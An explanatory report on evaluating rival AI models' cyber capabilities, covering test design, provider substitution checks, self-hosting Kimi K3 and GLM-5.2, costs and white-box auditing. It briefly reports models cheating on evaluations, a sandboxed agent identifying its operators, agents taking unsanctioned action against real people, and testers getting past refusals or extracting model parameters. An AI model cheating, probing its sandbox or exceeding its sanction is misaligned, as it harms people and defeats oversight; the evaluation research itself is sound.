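The first step is to choose tasks of varied difficulty, because a test can't rank models if they all pass or all fail. The institute used 70 short cyber tasks. It rated 18 as suitable for people with technical training but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years in the field. It also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps that depend on one another.

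The tasks should also be new to the model. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares public benchmarks to take-home tests, on which cheating is easy. A held-out benchmark helps, but even a newly written task can contain material the model may have seen in training. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Cutting off the model's internet access does not prevent this, because the memorised code is stored in its weights.

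Next, the tester fixes the scaffold and the token budget. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the short tasks and 100 million on a range. In separate work, AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A fixed budget also penalises a model that uses many tokens, as Semafor reports K3 does. To address this, the tester can plot progress against tokens spent, as AISI did for its ranges, to show whether a model was still advancing when its budget ran out.

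The tester then repeats each task, because a model's answers vary randomly and it may fail at a task it solved a minute earlier. UK AISI made five attempts at each short task and ten at the range. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% success rate therefore has a 41% chance of solving the task within five attempts. The 10% figure matters to a customer who tries once, while someone defending against an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to know the 41% figure.

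Testers need to report refusals separately from failures. If a model solves s tasks out of n and refuses r, its ability on the set lies between s/n and (s + r)/n. Fifty successes and twenty refusals in a hundred tasks give a range of 50% to 70%. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past this by asking again. Closed American models often refuse more persistently, and trying to get round their safeguards may breach the provider's terms.

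Testers can automate scoring when a task has a checkable outcome, such as retrieving a file from a target computer. But a model may get the correct result by cheating. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code after being explicitly told not to. Testers therefore need to read transcripts as well as count successes. Reading them is harder with closed American models, because developers now obscure the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind a model's answer, to guard against distillation.

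Finally, the tester states the uncertainty. Moonshot AI reports scores of 93.5% for K3 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The difference is about one question, and the sampling error on each score is roughly ±3.4 percentage points. Ten attempts at each of 41 tasks give less information than one attempt at each of 410, because repeated attempts share the same tasks. Error bars don't account for poor elicitation. UK AISI thought its study had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it had made no special effort to elicit each model's best performance.

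### What the provider can change unseen

The model behind an interface may differ from the original model, even if customers see the same name. A host can quantize the weights, storing them at lower precision, to save memory or suit its chips. Baseten, an American hosting company, says it often converts a new model's weights to a four-bit format designed for Nvidia's latest hardware. It did not need to convert K3, because Moonshot had already trained the model to run in another four-bit format.

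Filters and hidden instructions can also alter the answers, and some providers disclose this. According to Semafor, Claude Fable 5 passes even simple biology questions to a less powerful model. If a provider didn't disclose such a switch, the tested model would appear weak at biology.

The provider may also update the service during a test, so the second half measures a different model from the first. A tester can reduce this risk by alternating between the models being compared and by repeating a fixed set of control questions throughout. If the answers to these questions shift, the tester can tell that something has changed, but not what it was.

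A provider can keep every question sent to its interface. A rival could train its next model on those questions, so a secret test loses some of its value the first time anyone runs it through the rival's interface. UK AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models in its July study. It gave no reason, but this meant the developers did not receive its questions.

A provider may also recognise the tester from the account, the payment details, the network address or the wording of a well-known benchmark. Tests of agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, reveal more about the tester. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it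 and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. When an agent's model runs on a rival's servers, everything the agent reads is sent to those servers.

A provider that recognises a test can answer it with a special model. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. The company published the weights of a different version. Such tuning raises a score, as does training on logged questions, while filters and careless quantization usually lower it. An outsider who suspects interference therefore cannot correct for it without knowing which kind took place.

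### Statistical checks for a substituted model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the suspicion of substitution into a statistical question. The assessor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

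MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are two answers from the interface, b and b′ are two from the trusted copy, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are, for example by counting the positions where their characters match. If the two sources are identical, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the terms cancel to zero.

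Real samples never cancel exactly, so the assessor shuffles the labels marking where each answer came from, recalculates, and repeats this many times to learn how large a value chance alone produces. If the value calculated with the original labels is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it counts as evidence that the models differ.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical distortion about three times in four. The distortions included quantization and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

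The method needs a trusted copy of the model, and outsiders had no public copy of K3 before 27 July 2026. Once the weights were released, anyone who had saved answers from the earlier service could compare them with the public copy's answers. For a closed model such as Claude, the developer's interface has to serve as the reference. An assessor can then compare a reseller's answers with the developer's, or the developer's current answers with those from a month earlier, but cannot verify the developer's claim about which model it runs.

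*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. The researchers tested three providers and eight model configurations, and also used LLMmap, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers. At one provider, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers distinguishable from those of the official models on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. The researchers caution that passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

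A provider can exploit this limit by substituting another model on only a fraction q of requests. The true MMD² is then q² times its value under complete substitution. If one request in ten is substituted, MMD² falls to 1% of that value, and the assessor needs far more samples to detect the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that text-only tests were weak against this kind of mixing and against quantization. Token probabilities gave a stronger check where providers offered them.

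A failed test is also ambiguous, because it shows that the answers differ but not whether the substitute is worse. A harmless change in settings or software may be enough to cause a failure. To estimate capability, the assessor would still need to measure how many tasks each version solves.

### What outputs reveal about a hidden model

An interface that returns token probabilities can reveal the width of the model behind it, which is the number of values, d, in the model's hidden state. At each step, the model condenses the text so far into this hidden state, h. It then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, z = Wh, contains a score for each possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

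K3's width is 7,168, and its vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens. Each z therefore contains about 160,000 numbers, but the model calculates all of them from only 7,168. Suppose an outsider collects z for 10,000 prompts and stacks them as rows in a table. At most 7,168 of the rows can be independent, and the outsider could rebuild the others by scaling and adding those. Standard linear algebra finds the number of independent rows, called the table's rank, which reveals the width. Log probabilities work almost as well, since they differ from the scores in z by one constant per prompt and so raise the rank by at most one.

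Few services return all 160,000 values, but in 2024 some let customers see the top few and add a bonus to any token. A customer could reconstruct the full list by boosting different tokens into view in turn and subtracting the bonus. Carlini and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to find widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's small models Ada and Babbage. For less than $20, they also recovered the models' final matrix W, apart from a change of coordinates that no outsider could determine. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but agreed not to publish it.

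OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One defence the researchers proposed was to stop customers from combining the bonus with token probabilities in the same request. The method is now mainly of historical interest, and it revealed only a model's width, not its total size. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 all have a width of 7,168, but about 671 billion, 1 trillion and 2.8 trillion weights respectively.

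A model's price is a poor guide to its size. UK AISI estimated that a range run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised prices. Moonshot's lowest rate for K3 in the price list published by Northflank (2026) is $0.30 per million tokens, for input that its servers have recently processed. The same run with K3 would cost at least $30, or 25 times as much. K3 is only 1.75 times as large as V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights according to the hosting company Qubrid. The prices reflect discounts, hardware and commercial strategy as well as the amount of computation.

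Speed sets a somewhat firmer limit on the model's size. To generate a token, a server has to read from memory the weights used for that token. If the chips can read B bytes per second, each weight takes b bytes and the service generates v tokens per second, then a simple server can use at most B/(b × v) weights per token. An outsider can measure v but has to guess B and b, and the formula doesn't apply to servers that draft several tokens ahead and check them together, as some do. Even a good estimate would count only the active weights, which are a small fraction of K3's total.

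Informed guesses about the size of closed models span a wide range. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi put 2.8 trillion weights near the top of the possible sizes for Claude Opus and near the bottom for Mythos.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In their joint assessment of 23 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI did not name the service they used to test K3. Moonshot's own interface was the obvious route, but Baseten had received the weights before their public release, so other hosts may have had working copies. A private arrangement is also possible.

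The institutes said they ran only some tests because of the hosting setup, which may have lacked capacity. Thezvi described access as "spotty" that week, and Moonshot had closed new subscriptions. Ten range attempts could use a billion tokens, and UK AISI's 70 short tasks, at five attempts each, could use another 875 million. The institutes may also have worried about exposing secret questions. UK AISI had already said it would wait until the weights came out to test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models. But it ran one of its own ranges on K3, so secrecy was probably not the only reason.

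The institutes compared K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. They also used The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

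| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Tasks on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | None reported | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

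The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit.

The trade publication TechInformed explains that ExploitBench gives credit for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 earned its 32% on the less advanced capabilities, so the score does not mean that it solved a third of the tasks. The 32 steps of the range are also unequal, since the later ones take longer and require more specialist knowledge. The ten runs averaged step 17 and one completed all 32 steps, so the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average.

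K3 may be able to write a full exploit even though it produced none in 41 attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 41 independent attempts is (1 − p)^41, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41), or about 7%. The result is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 7%, at one-sided 95% confidence. If the tasks differ in difficulty, this limit still applies to the average rate across them. At 7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts at a typical task would have about an even chance of getting at least one full exploit.

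K3's one completed attack in ten attempts gives an even less precise estimate. The exact two-sided 95% interval for its true completion rate runs from about 0.3% to about 45%. If K3 and the best American model had the same true rate, counts as far apart as one and seven would still occur about 2% of the time. For the second-best model, which completed six, the figure is about 6%, so the completion counts alone barely separate it from K3. The average steps and the missing exploits are better evidence that K3 was behind.

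K3 may have looked weaker than it was because the host ran it imperfectly or because it needed more tokens than the budget allowed. Refusals are an unlikely cause, since UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The American models' safeguards were switched off, so filtering did little to lower either side's results. The range was easier than a real network because it had a route deliberately built into it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's one success shows that it could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network once someone had given it a way in.

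The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because public American models refuse much of this work, so their outputs contain few examples for another model to learn from. But the test scores fit other explanations equally well.

Neither institute appears to have published a test of K3 on its released weights. UK AISI's list of publications up to 26 October contains none, and the joint assessment, as updated on 12 August, still based K3's overall cyber estimate on ExploitBench alone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI had turned to GLM-5.3, which it called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Testing K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, would not fill the gap either, because Moonshot said that it had reduced that model's offensive cyber ability (AsiaOne,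 *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

The nearest comparison is Anthropic's larger test of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), against 56 of 410 (about 14%) for Claude Mythos Preview. A model with a 12% average rate would have at most a 0.5% chance of producing no full exploits in the institutes' 41 attempts, so K3 was probably weaker than GLM-5.3 at this task. The comparison is loose because Anthropic used its own set-up. Mythos Preview's rate in Anthropic's test is also far below the 49% that the institutes recorded for the unnamed leading American models, which shows how much the choice of model or test conditions can matter.

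### Closed American models, tested from China

On 27 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A Chinese assessor can measure the leading American model directly only through an interface. The interface is also the only place to observe the service that customers get, including its fallbacks, waiting times and account bans.

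Chinese institutes have tested American models this way for several years. In December 2024 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published results for more than 100 Chinese and foreign models on its FlagEval platform. In the part of the test that relied on judgements of answers in Chinese, models from ByteDance and Baidu took the first two places, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came first on questions with objective answers, so the institute could have cited its results as evidence that either country led.

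Other Chinese groups have looked for dangerous abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested American closed models as well as Chinese ones on cyber attack, biological and chemical knowledge, persuasion and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its most serious thresholds. In November 2025, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a monitoring platform that scores models from Chinese, American and European developers on similar risks.

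Chinese developers' benchmark tables are less one-sided than their commercial interest might suggest. Moonshot reports a score of 23.4% for its K3 model on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, compared with 28.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Fable score includes fallbacks, so K3 may trail Anthropic's underlying model by more.

The way these testers get access can cause errors. Because OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in China, an assessor in Beijing needs a foreign partner, an authorised cloud service or an unofficial reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* examined these resellers. If a Chinese tester uses one to score GPT-5, the score may belong to a different model, and the tester would need official access to find out.

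## Running the rival's model on one's own machines

An assessor who has a model's weights can run it without a reseller or the developer's service. American evaluators of Chinese models usually have the weights. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 explains in an appendix how its staff ran the model, and covers most of the choices another laboratory would face.

### How CAISI hosted GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers under its own control. It sent nothing to Z.ai's interface or to the other companies that host the model. It did the same with DeepSeek's models, but it could access the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison only through cloud services.

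CAISI then had to choose a numerical precision for GLM-5.2, which exists in a 16-bit version and a quantized 8-bit version called FP8. It chose FP8 because a listing on OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai was serving that version to its own users. This suits an assessor who wants to know what Z.ai's customers get. An assessor who wants to know the most the model can do might prefer the 16-bit version, in case quantization reduces performance, but would need about twice the memory for the weights.

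CAISI applied the settings that Z.ai recommends, including the system prompt, the length limits, the maximum amount of reasoning, and the temperature and top-p, which control how often the model picks less likely tokens. CAISI also preserved the model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next, an issue Moonshot AI had warned K3 users about. The right settings can depend on the task. Moonshot AI ran K3 with a top-p of 0.95 on single-step questions and 1.0 on agent tasks.

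To rule out errors in its setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. CAISI's GPQA score for GLM-5.2 was 91.4%, and Moonshot's results table for K3 lists the same model at 91.2%. If the server had garbled the model's output or cut its answers short, the score would probably have been much lower. The match also suggests that the 8-bit version loses little on questions like these.

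This check can miss smaller faults. On GPQA Diamond, a loss of two percentage points is only four questions, which random variation between runs could hide. Both tests also consist of self-contained problems, while some configuration faults appear only after many steps, when the scaffold drops part of the model's reasoning or the context overflows. An assessor could look for these faults by also trying to reproduce a published result on a long agent task. That is harder because developers often use their own scaffolds for such tasks, as Moonshot did for most of K3's programming tests.

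In early 2026, NIST asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for CAISI, according to Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. It wanted firms that could set up newly released models quickly, provide validated outputs and keep no record of the data that passed through. With such a contractor, CAISI would again depend on someone else's machines, but it would choose the operator and could bind it by contract. The GLM-5.2 assessment does not name a hosting company.

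An assessor who hosts the model can disconnect the whole test from the internet, whereas testing a closed model requires at least a connection to its provider. Isolation matters most in cyber tests. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its later post on the incident concerns Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5. If an open-weight model is self-hosted, its developer cannot notice or stop such a run, so the host is solely responsible for containment.

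### The doubts that hosting removes, and those it leaves

An assessor that hosts the model knows which model it is testing, and the rival cannot swap or update it during a test. The assessor can also compute a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Another laboratory can use the hash to confirm that it has the same file.

Assessors who rent an open-weight model don't have this assurance. In November 2026, A Security, an Israeli company, compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 with five closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company's earlier DeepSeek runs through one provider had heavy fallback, so it locked the route to a different provider.

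A self-hosted model also runs without the developer's filters. CAISI added no safeguards to GLM-5.2, since someone who downloaded the model would run it without any. CAISI cautioned that tests through Z.ai's interface might give different results, especially on safeguards and security.

The developer also cannot withdraw a model that runs on the assessor's machines, or log the assessor's questions. Keeping the questions private matters for secret tests such as PortBench, a CAISI benchmark in which the model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language.

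These assurances apply only to the published file. The developer may offer a different version elsewhere, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena.

The weights also don't show which tests the developer trained the model on. CAISI used PortBench partly for this reason. GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and by 36 points on PortBench. The larger gap on PortBench could mean that training on public problems had inflated GLM-5.2's SWE-bench Verified score.

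The comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 gives less support to this explanation. Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 grew from 12 points on SWE-bench Verified to 19 on PortBench, but GLM-5.2 also scored much lower on PortBench, which leaves more room for a gap. Opus 4.8's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both benchmarks. PortBench may instead require something that GPT-5.5 does unusually well.

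New tests can reduce the problem, but they take work to build. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI wrote with CAISI, which the government had by then renamed CAISSI. Experts curated the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

CAISI had full access to GLM-5.2's weights, but it used them only to produce outputs. It asked the model questions, gave it tasks to carry out as an agent, tried to get past its refusals, and scored the results. The assessment reports no measurements of the model's internal activity and no retraining.

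CAISI also did not test any model with its trained refusals removed. In the capability tests, the American models ran without their outer filters, and GLM-5.2 had no such filters, so the only refusals left were those trained into the models' weights. These probably did little to lower GLM-5.2's results on exploit development, because the model never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked, which ran for up to 300 turns each.

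It did refuse most of a separate set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. A test of such requests would measure how often the model refuses more than how skilled it is. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover only prompting, and a person with the weights can also retrain it to remove the refusals.

### How far the setup moves a score

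On its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies on GLM-5.2's Hugging Face page. The prompt asks the model for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The five models in CAISI's table are within 3.7 percentage points of each other on each of the three tests, so without the prompt GLM-5.2 would have come last on all three, assuming the other models' scores stayed the same. Some of the gain may come from clearer formatting, because an automatic grader can miss a correct answer buried in a long explanation.

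CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' for all models. CAISI thinks the likely causes are differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. It allowed 500,000 "weighted" tokens per problem, and 1 million on PortBench and on its set of hacking puzzles. The weighted total is

output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens.

An agent rereads its growing history at every step, so the last term counts the same text many times. Suppose a run produces 300,000 tokens and takes in 500,000 different input tokens, which it rereads until the total input reaches 20 million. The weighted total is 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000, or 815,000, which is within the 1 million limit. UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges has no such weighting, so the two institutes' budgets aren't directly comparable.

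A time limit would be worse than a turn limit for testing a self-hosted model, because a slow server would lower the model's score. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) limits the number of turns for this reason. A turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call, however long they take. The paper cites a competing benchmark on which some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours.

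Lee and Brumley also measured the effect of reminders during a run, which told a model to keep working or to submit what it had. With reminders, GPT-5.5 could control memory inside the browser's JavaScript engine for 22 of 41 flaws, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and interface failures cut short about three times as many of its runs. Mythos Preview wrote full exploits for 18 flaws without reminders and 16 with them. Using the same setup for every model can therefore help one and hinder another. CAISI ran its version of ExploitBench with the reminders on.

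*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) found a much larger effect with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. On 21 of the ExploitBench flaws, the same weights scored 32.4% when the run ended as soon as the model stopped working, and 67.0% when the software kept it going for up to 2,000 turns and periodically condensed its history. On the full benchmark, more than 90% of the runs without this help ended because the model stopped with turns still available.

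If CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 is too low, it is probably too low by much less. CAISI already included reminders in its runs, though it stopped them at 300 messages. Kang and colleagues also chose flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, which left more room for improvement than the whole set would. They used OpenRouter, so an assessor can make this kind of improvement without the weights. An assessor who hosts the model properly would still need to work on eliciting its best performance.

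UK AISI thought its setup had probably understated the capabilities of open-weight models only slightly. For exploit development, the MiMo result suggests the shortfall could be larger. But better elicitation can also raise the closed models' scores. When UK AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, it matched each open model with the same closed models as before. An estimate of the gap may therefore be accurate even when both sides' scores are too low.

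Changing the scaffold sometimes makes almost no difference. K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, with Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3% with a simple public one. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, it scored slightly higher with Anthropic's scaffold (73.7%) than with Moonshot's (72.9%). These are the developer's figures. All three scaffolds presumably worked properly, so the results don't show how K3 would perform with a scaffold that handled its reasoning incorrectly.

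The assessor's hardware can affect the test too. Moonshot ran some tests on H20 chips, a less powerful Nvidia product made for the Chinese market, instead of the H100s used in the official setup. For one benchmark that includes programming for graphics chips, it used a version of the tasks with speed requirements recalibrated for the H20. Its scores on that benchmark may not match those from an American laboratory.

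CAISI's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 also changed within a week, from 21.4% in the assessment that NIST released on 17 July to 24% in the joint UK AISI and CAISI report on K3, released on 23 July. Neither document explains the difference, and the joint report leaves out the number of attempts, the turn limit and whether the reminders were on.

The 2.6-point difference could be due to chance, but that is not very likely. The standard error on the first score is 0.9 points. If the second score is equally precise and independent of the first, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

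A change in scoring could easily explain the gap between GLM-5.2's two scores, 21.4% and 24%. Lee and Brumley run each task three times and credit the model with everything it achieved in any of the runs, while other testers average the runs. Kang and colleagues report both figures for the same runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an average of 21.9% and a combined score of 25.3%. A different turn limit or a small change to the scaffold could have a similar effect. K3, at 32%, is ahead of GLM-5.2 with either score, as the joint report found, but its lead is about a third larger with the lower one.

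### Hardware and running costs

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. Moonshot's model card for K3 gives no file size, but it gives enough information to check the published figure of 1.56 terabytes. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in a format called MXFP4. Each weight takes 4 bits, and every group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which makes 4.25 bits per weight. The total is

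2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 trillion bytes, or 1.49 terabytes.

The remaining 0.07 terabytes probably comes from parts of the model stored at higher precision.

A server usually holds eight of Nvidia's H200 or newer B300 processors. Eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have about 1.13 terabytes in total, so K3 needs two such servers. Eight B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, have about 2.3 terabytes, so one server can hold the model and leave about 0.7 terabytes for the text K3 is working on. The model card lists a Dell server with B300s as compatible. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but this is more relevant to a company serving many customers at once. An assessor can use fewer chips but has to accept slower runs.

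Rental prices depend on the supplier and the length of the contract. At an assumed $5 per processor per hour, the B300 server costs $40 an hour, or $6,720 for a week of continuous use. Two H200 servers cost twice as much. A group of 64 processors costs $320 an hour, or nearly $54,000 a week.

The alternative is to pay by the token. UK AISI used the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of one attempt at a cyber range and of shorter tasks. For the shorter tasks, it paired GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, and averaged costs over only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

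| Model | One range attempt, 100 million tokens | Ten attempts | Average per short task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $460 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | about $850 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $11.90 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | about $850 | $12.50 |

The price per token does not by itself determine the cost of solving a task. For the same number of tokens on the range, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, but on the short tasks it was about 45 times cheaper. GLM-5.2, by contrast, was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 on the range and 2.5 times cheaper on the short tasks.

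In A Security's test on web application flaws, GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 per confirmed finding, compared with $9.54 for Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash and $0.81 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Infosecurity Magazine notes that these figures leave out parts of a full scan, and that A Security used official prices for GLM-5.3 but its actual spending for the other models.

DeepSeek's $1.19 works out to just over one cent per million tokens. The rate is probably this low only because most of the tokens in a long run are text that the server has already processed and stored, for which providers charge very little. In Kang and colleagues' price list for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newly generated token costs 94 times as much as a stored one. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to the developers instead of through an intermediary, so that stored text was reused about 99% of the time, halved their costs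 without changing the models' scores.

UK AISI warned that real computing costs might differ from its estimates. An assessor who rents a server pays for all the time it is rented, including idle time. At $40 an hour, a single GLM-5.2 range attempt would have to finish in about 70 minutes to match the $46 price, and a DeepSeek attempt in under two minutes to match its lower price. Running many attempts at once can reduce the cost of each. UK AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops testing on a task once the estimate for that task is precise.

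These sums are small for a government. Lee and Brumley's 123 runs per model, three for each of 41 flaws, cost about $800 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1 and about $25,000 with Mythos Preview, based on average costs per run. Self-hosting can cost more than paying by the token, but a week on one B300 server would still cost about a quarter as much as the Mythos Preview runs. A university group would find the expense harder to justify, particularly if it is testing with public questions that the developer has already seen.

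## Retraining the model and examining its internals

CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but tested only its outputs. It could also have retrained the model or examined the calculations behind its answers. Since 2024, several research groups have tested how much these methods add by planting a secret in a model and having testers with different levels of access look for it. In these experiments, retraining recovered hidden abilities better than prompting did. Reading the model's internal activity was less reliable, and in a large comparison from 2026 the most useful tools needed only the model's outputs.

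### The argument for deeper access

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues reviewed the techniques that auditors can't use when they see only a model's outputs. The most important ones for assessing a rival's model are using gradients to search for failures, fine-tuning the model, and reading its internal activity.

To see how much work gradients save, take an image classifier that labels pictures of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so that each picture x is a list of 150,528 numbers. A tester who sees only the classifier's score f(x) can estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time by a small amount ε:

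∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + εeᵢ) − f(x)] / ε,

where eᵢ picks out the i-th number. One estimate takes 150,529 queries. With the weights, a single pass forwards and backwards through the classifier gives the whole gradient, and the tester can then adjust every number at once in the direction most likely to cause an error. Many black-box attacks are slow approximations of this calculation.

Text is harder to search this way because there is nothing halfway between two words. Researchers can use gradients to shortlist promising wording changes and then try them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Some also work on other models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from attacking an open-weight model first. An assessor with only interface access to a closed model can therefore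 get some of the benefit of white-box access from a different model. But this kind of search mostly finds ways to make a model misbehave, and does little to show how many programming problems the model can solve.

With the weights, a tester can also alter the model's internal activity directly instead of searching for a prompt that has the same effect. If the model still behaves safely, that is stronger evidence of its safety than good behavior on ordinary prompts. If it misbehaves, the tester doesn't yet know whether any real input could put the model in that state.

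Fine-tuning can show whether a model can do a task it refuses to do. Developers train models not to use harmful knowledge picked up from the internet, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of new examples almost entirely undid this training. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Unsuccessful fine-tuning is weak evidence too, because finding the right settings can take weeks or months. The developer already has those settings, but a foreign assessor who downloads only the weights may have to find them again.

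The simplest tool for reading internal activity is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden state h and calculates

p = σ(w · h + b).

The tester chooses w and b using labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Prompting can only find examples of flattery or fail to find them. If no probe could tell from the hidden state whether the user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have better evidence that the model wasn't adjusting its answers. A probe that could tell would be weaker evidence that the model was adjusting them, because a model can represent a fact without acting on it.

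Asking the model to explain its answers is not a good substitute for examining its internals. According to Casper and colleagues, the explanations that language models generate for their answers tend not to match the process that produced them.

### The argument for outputs

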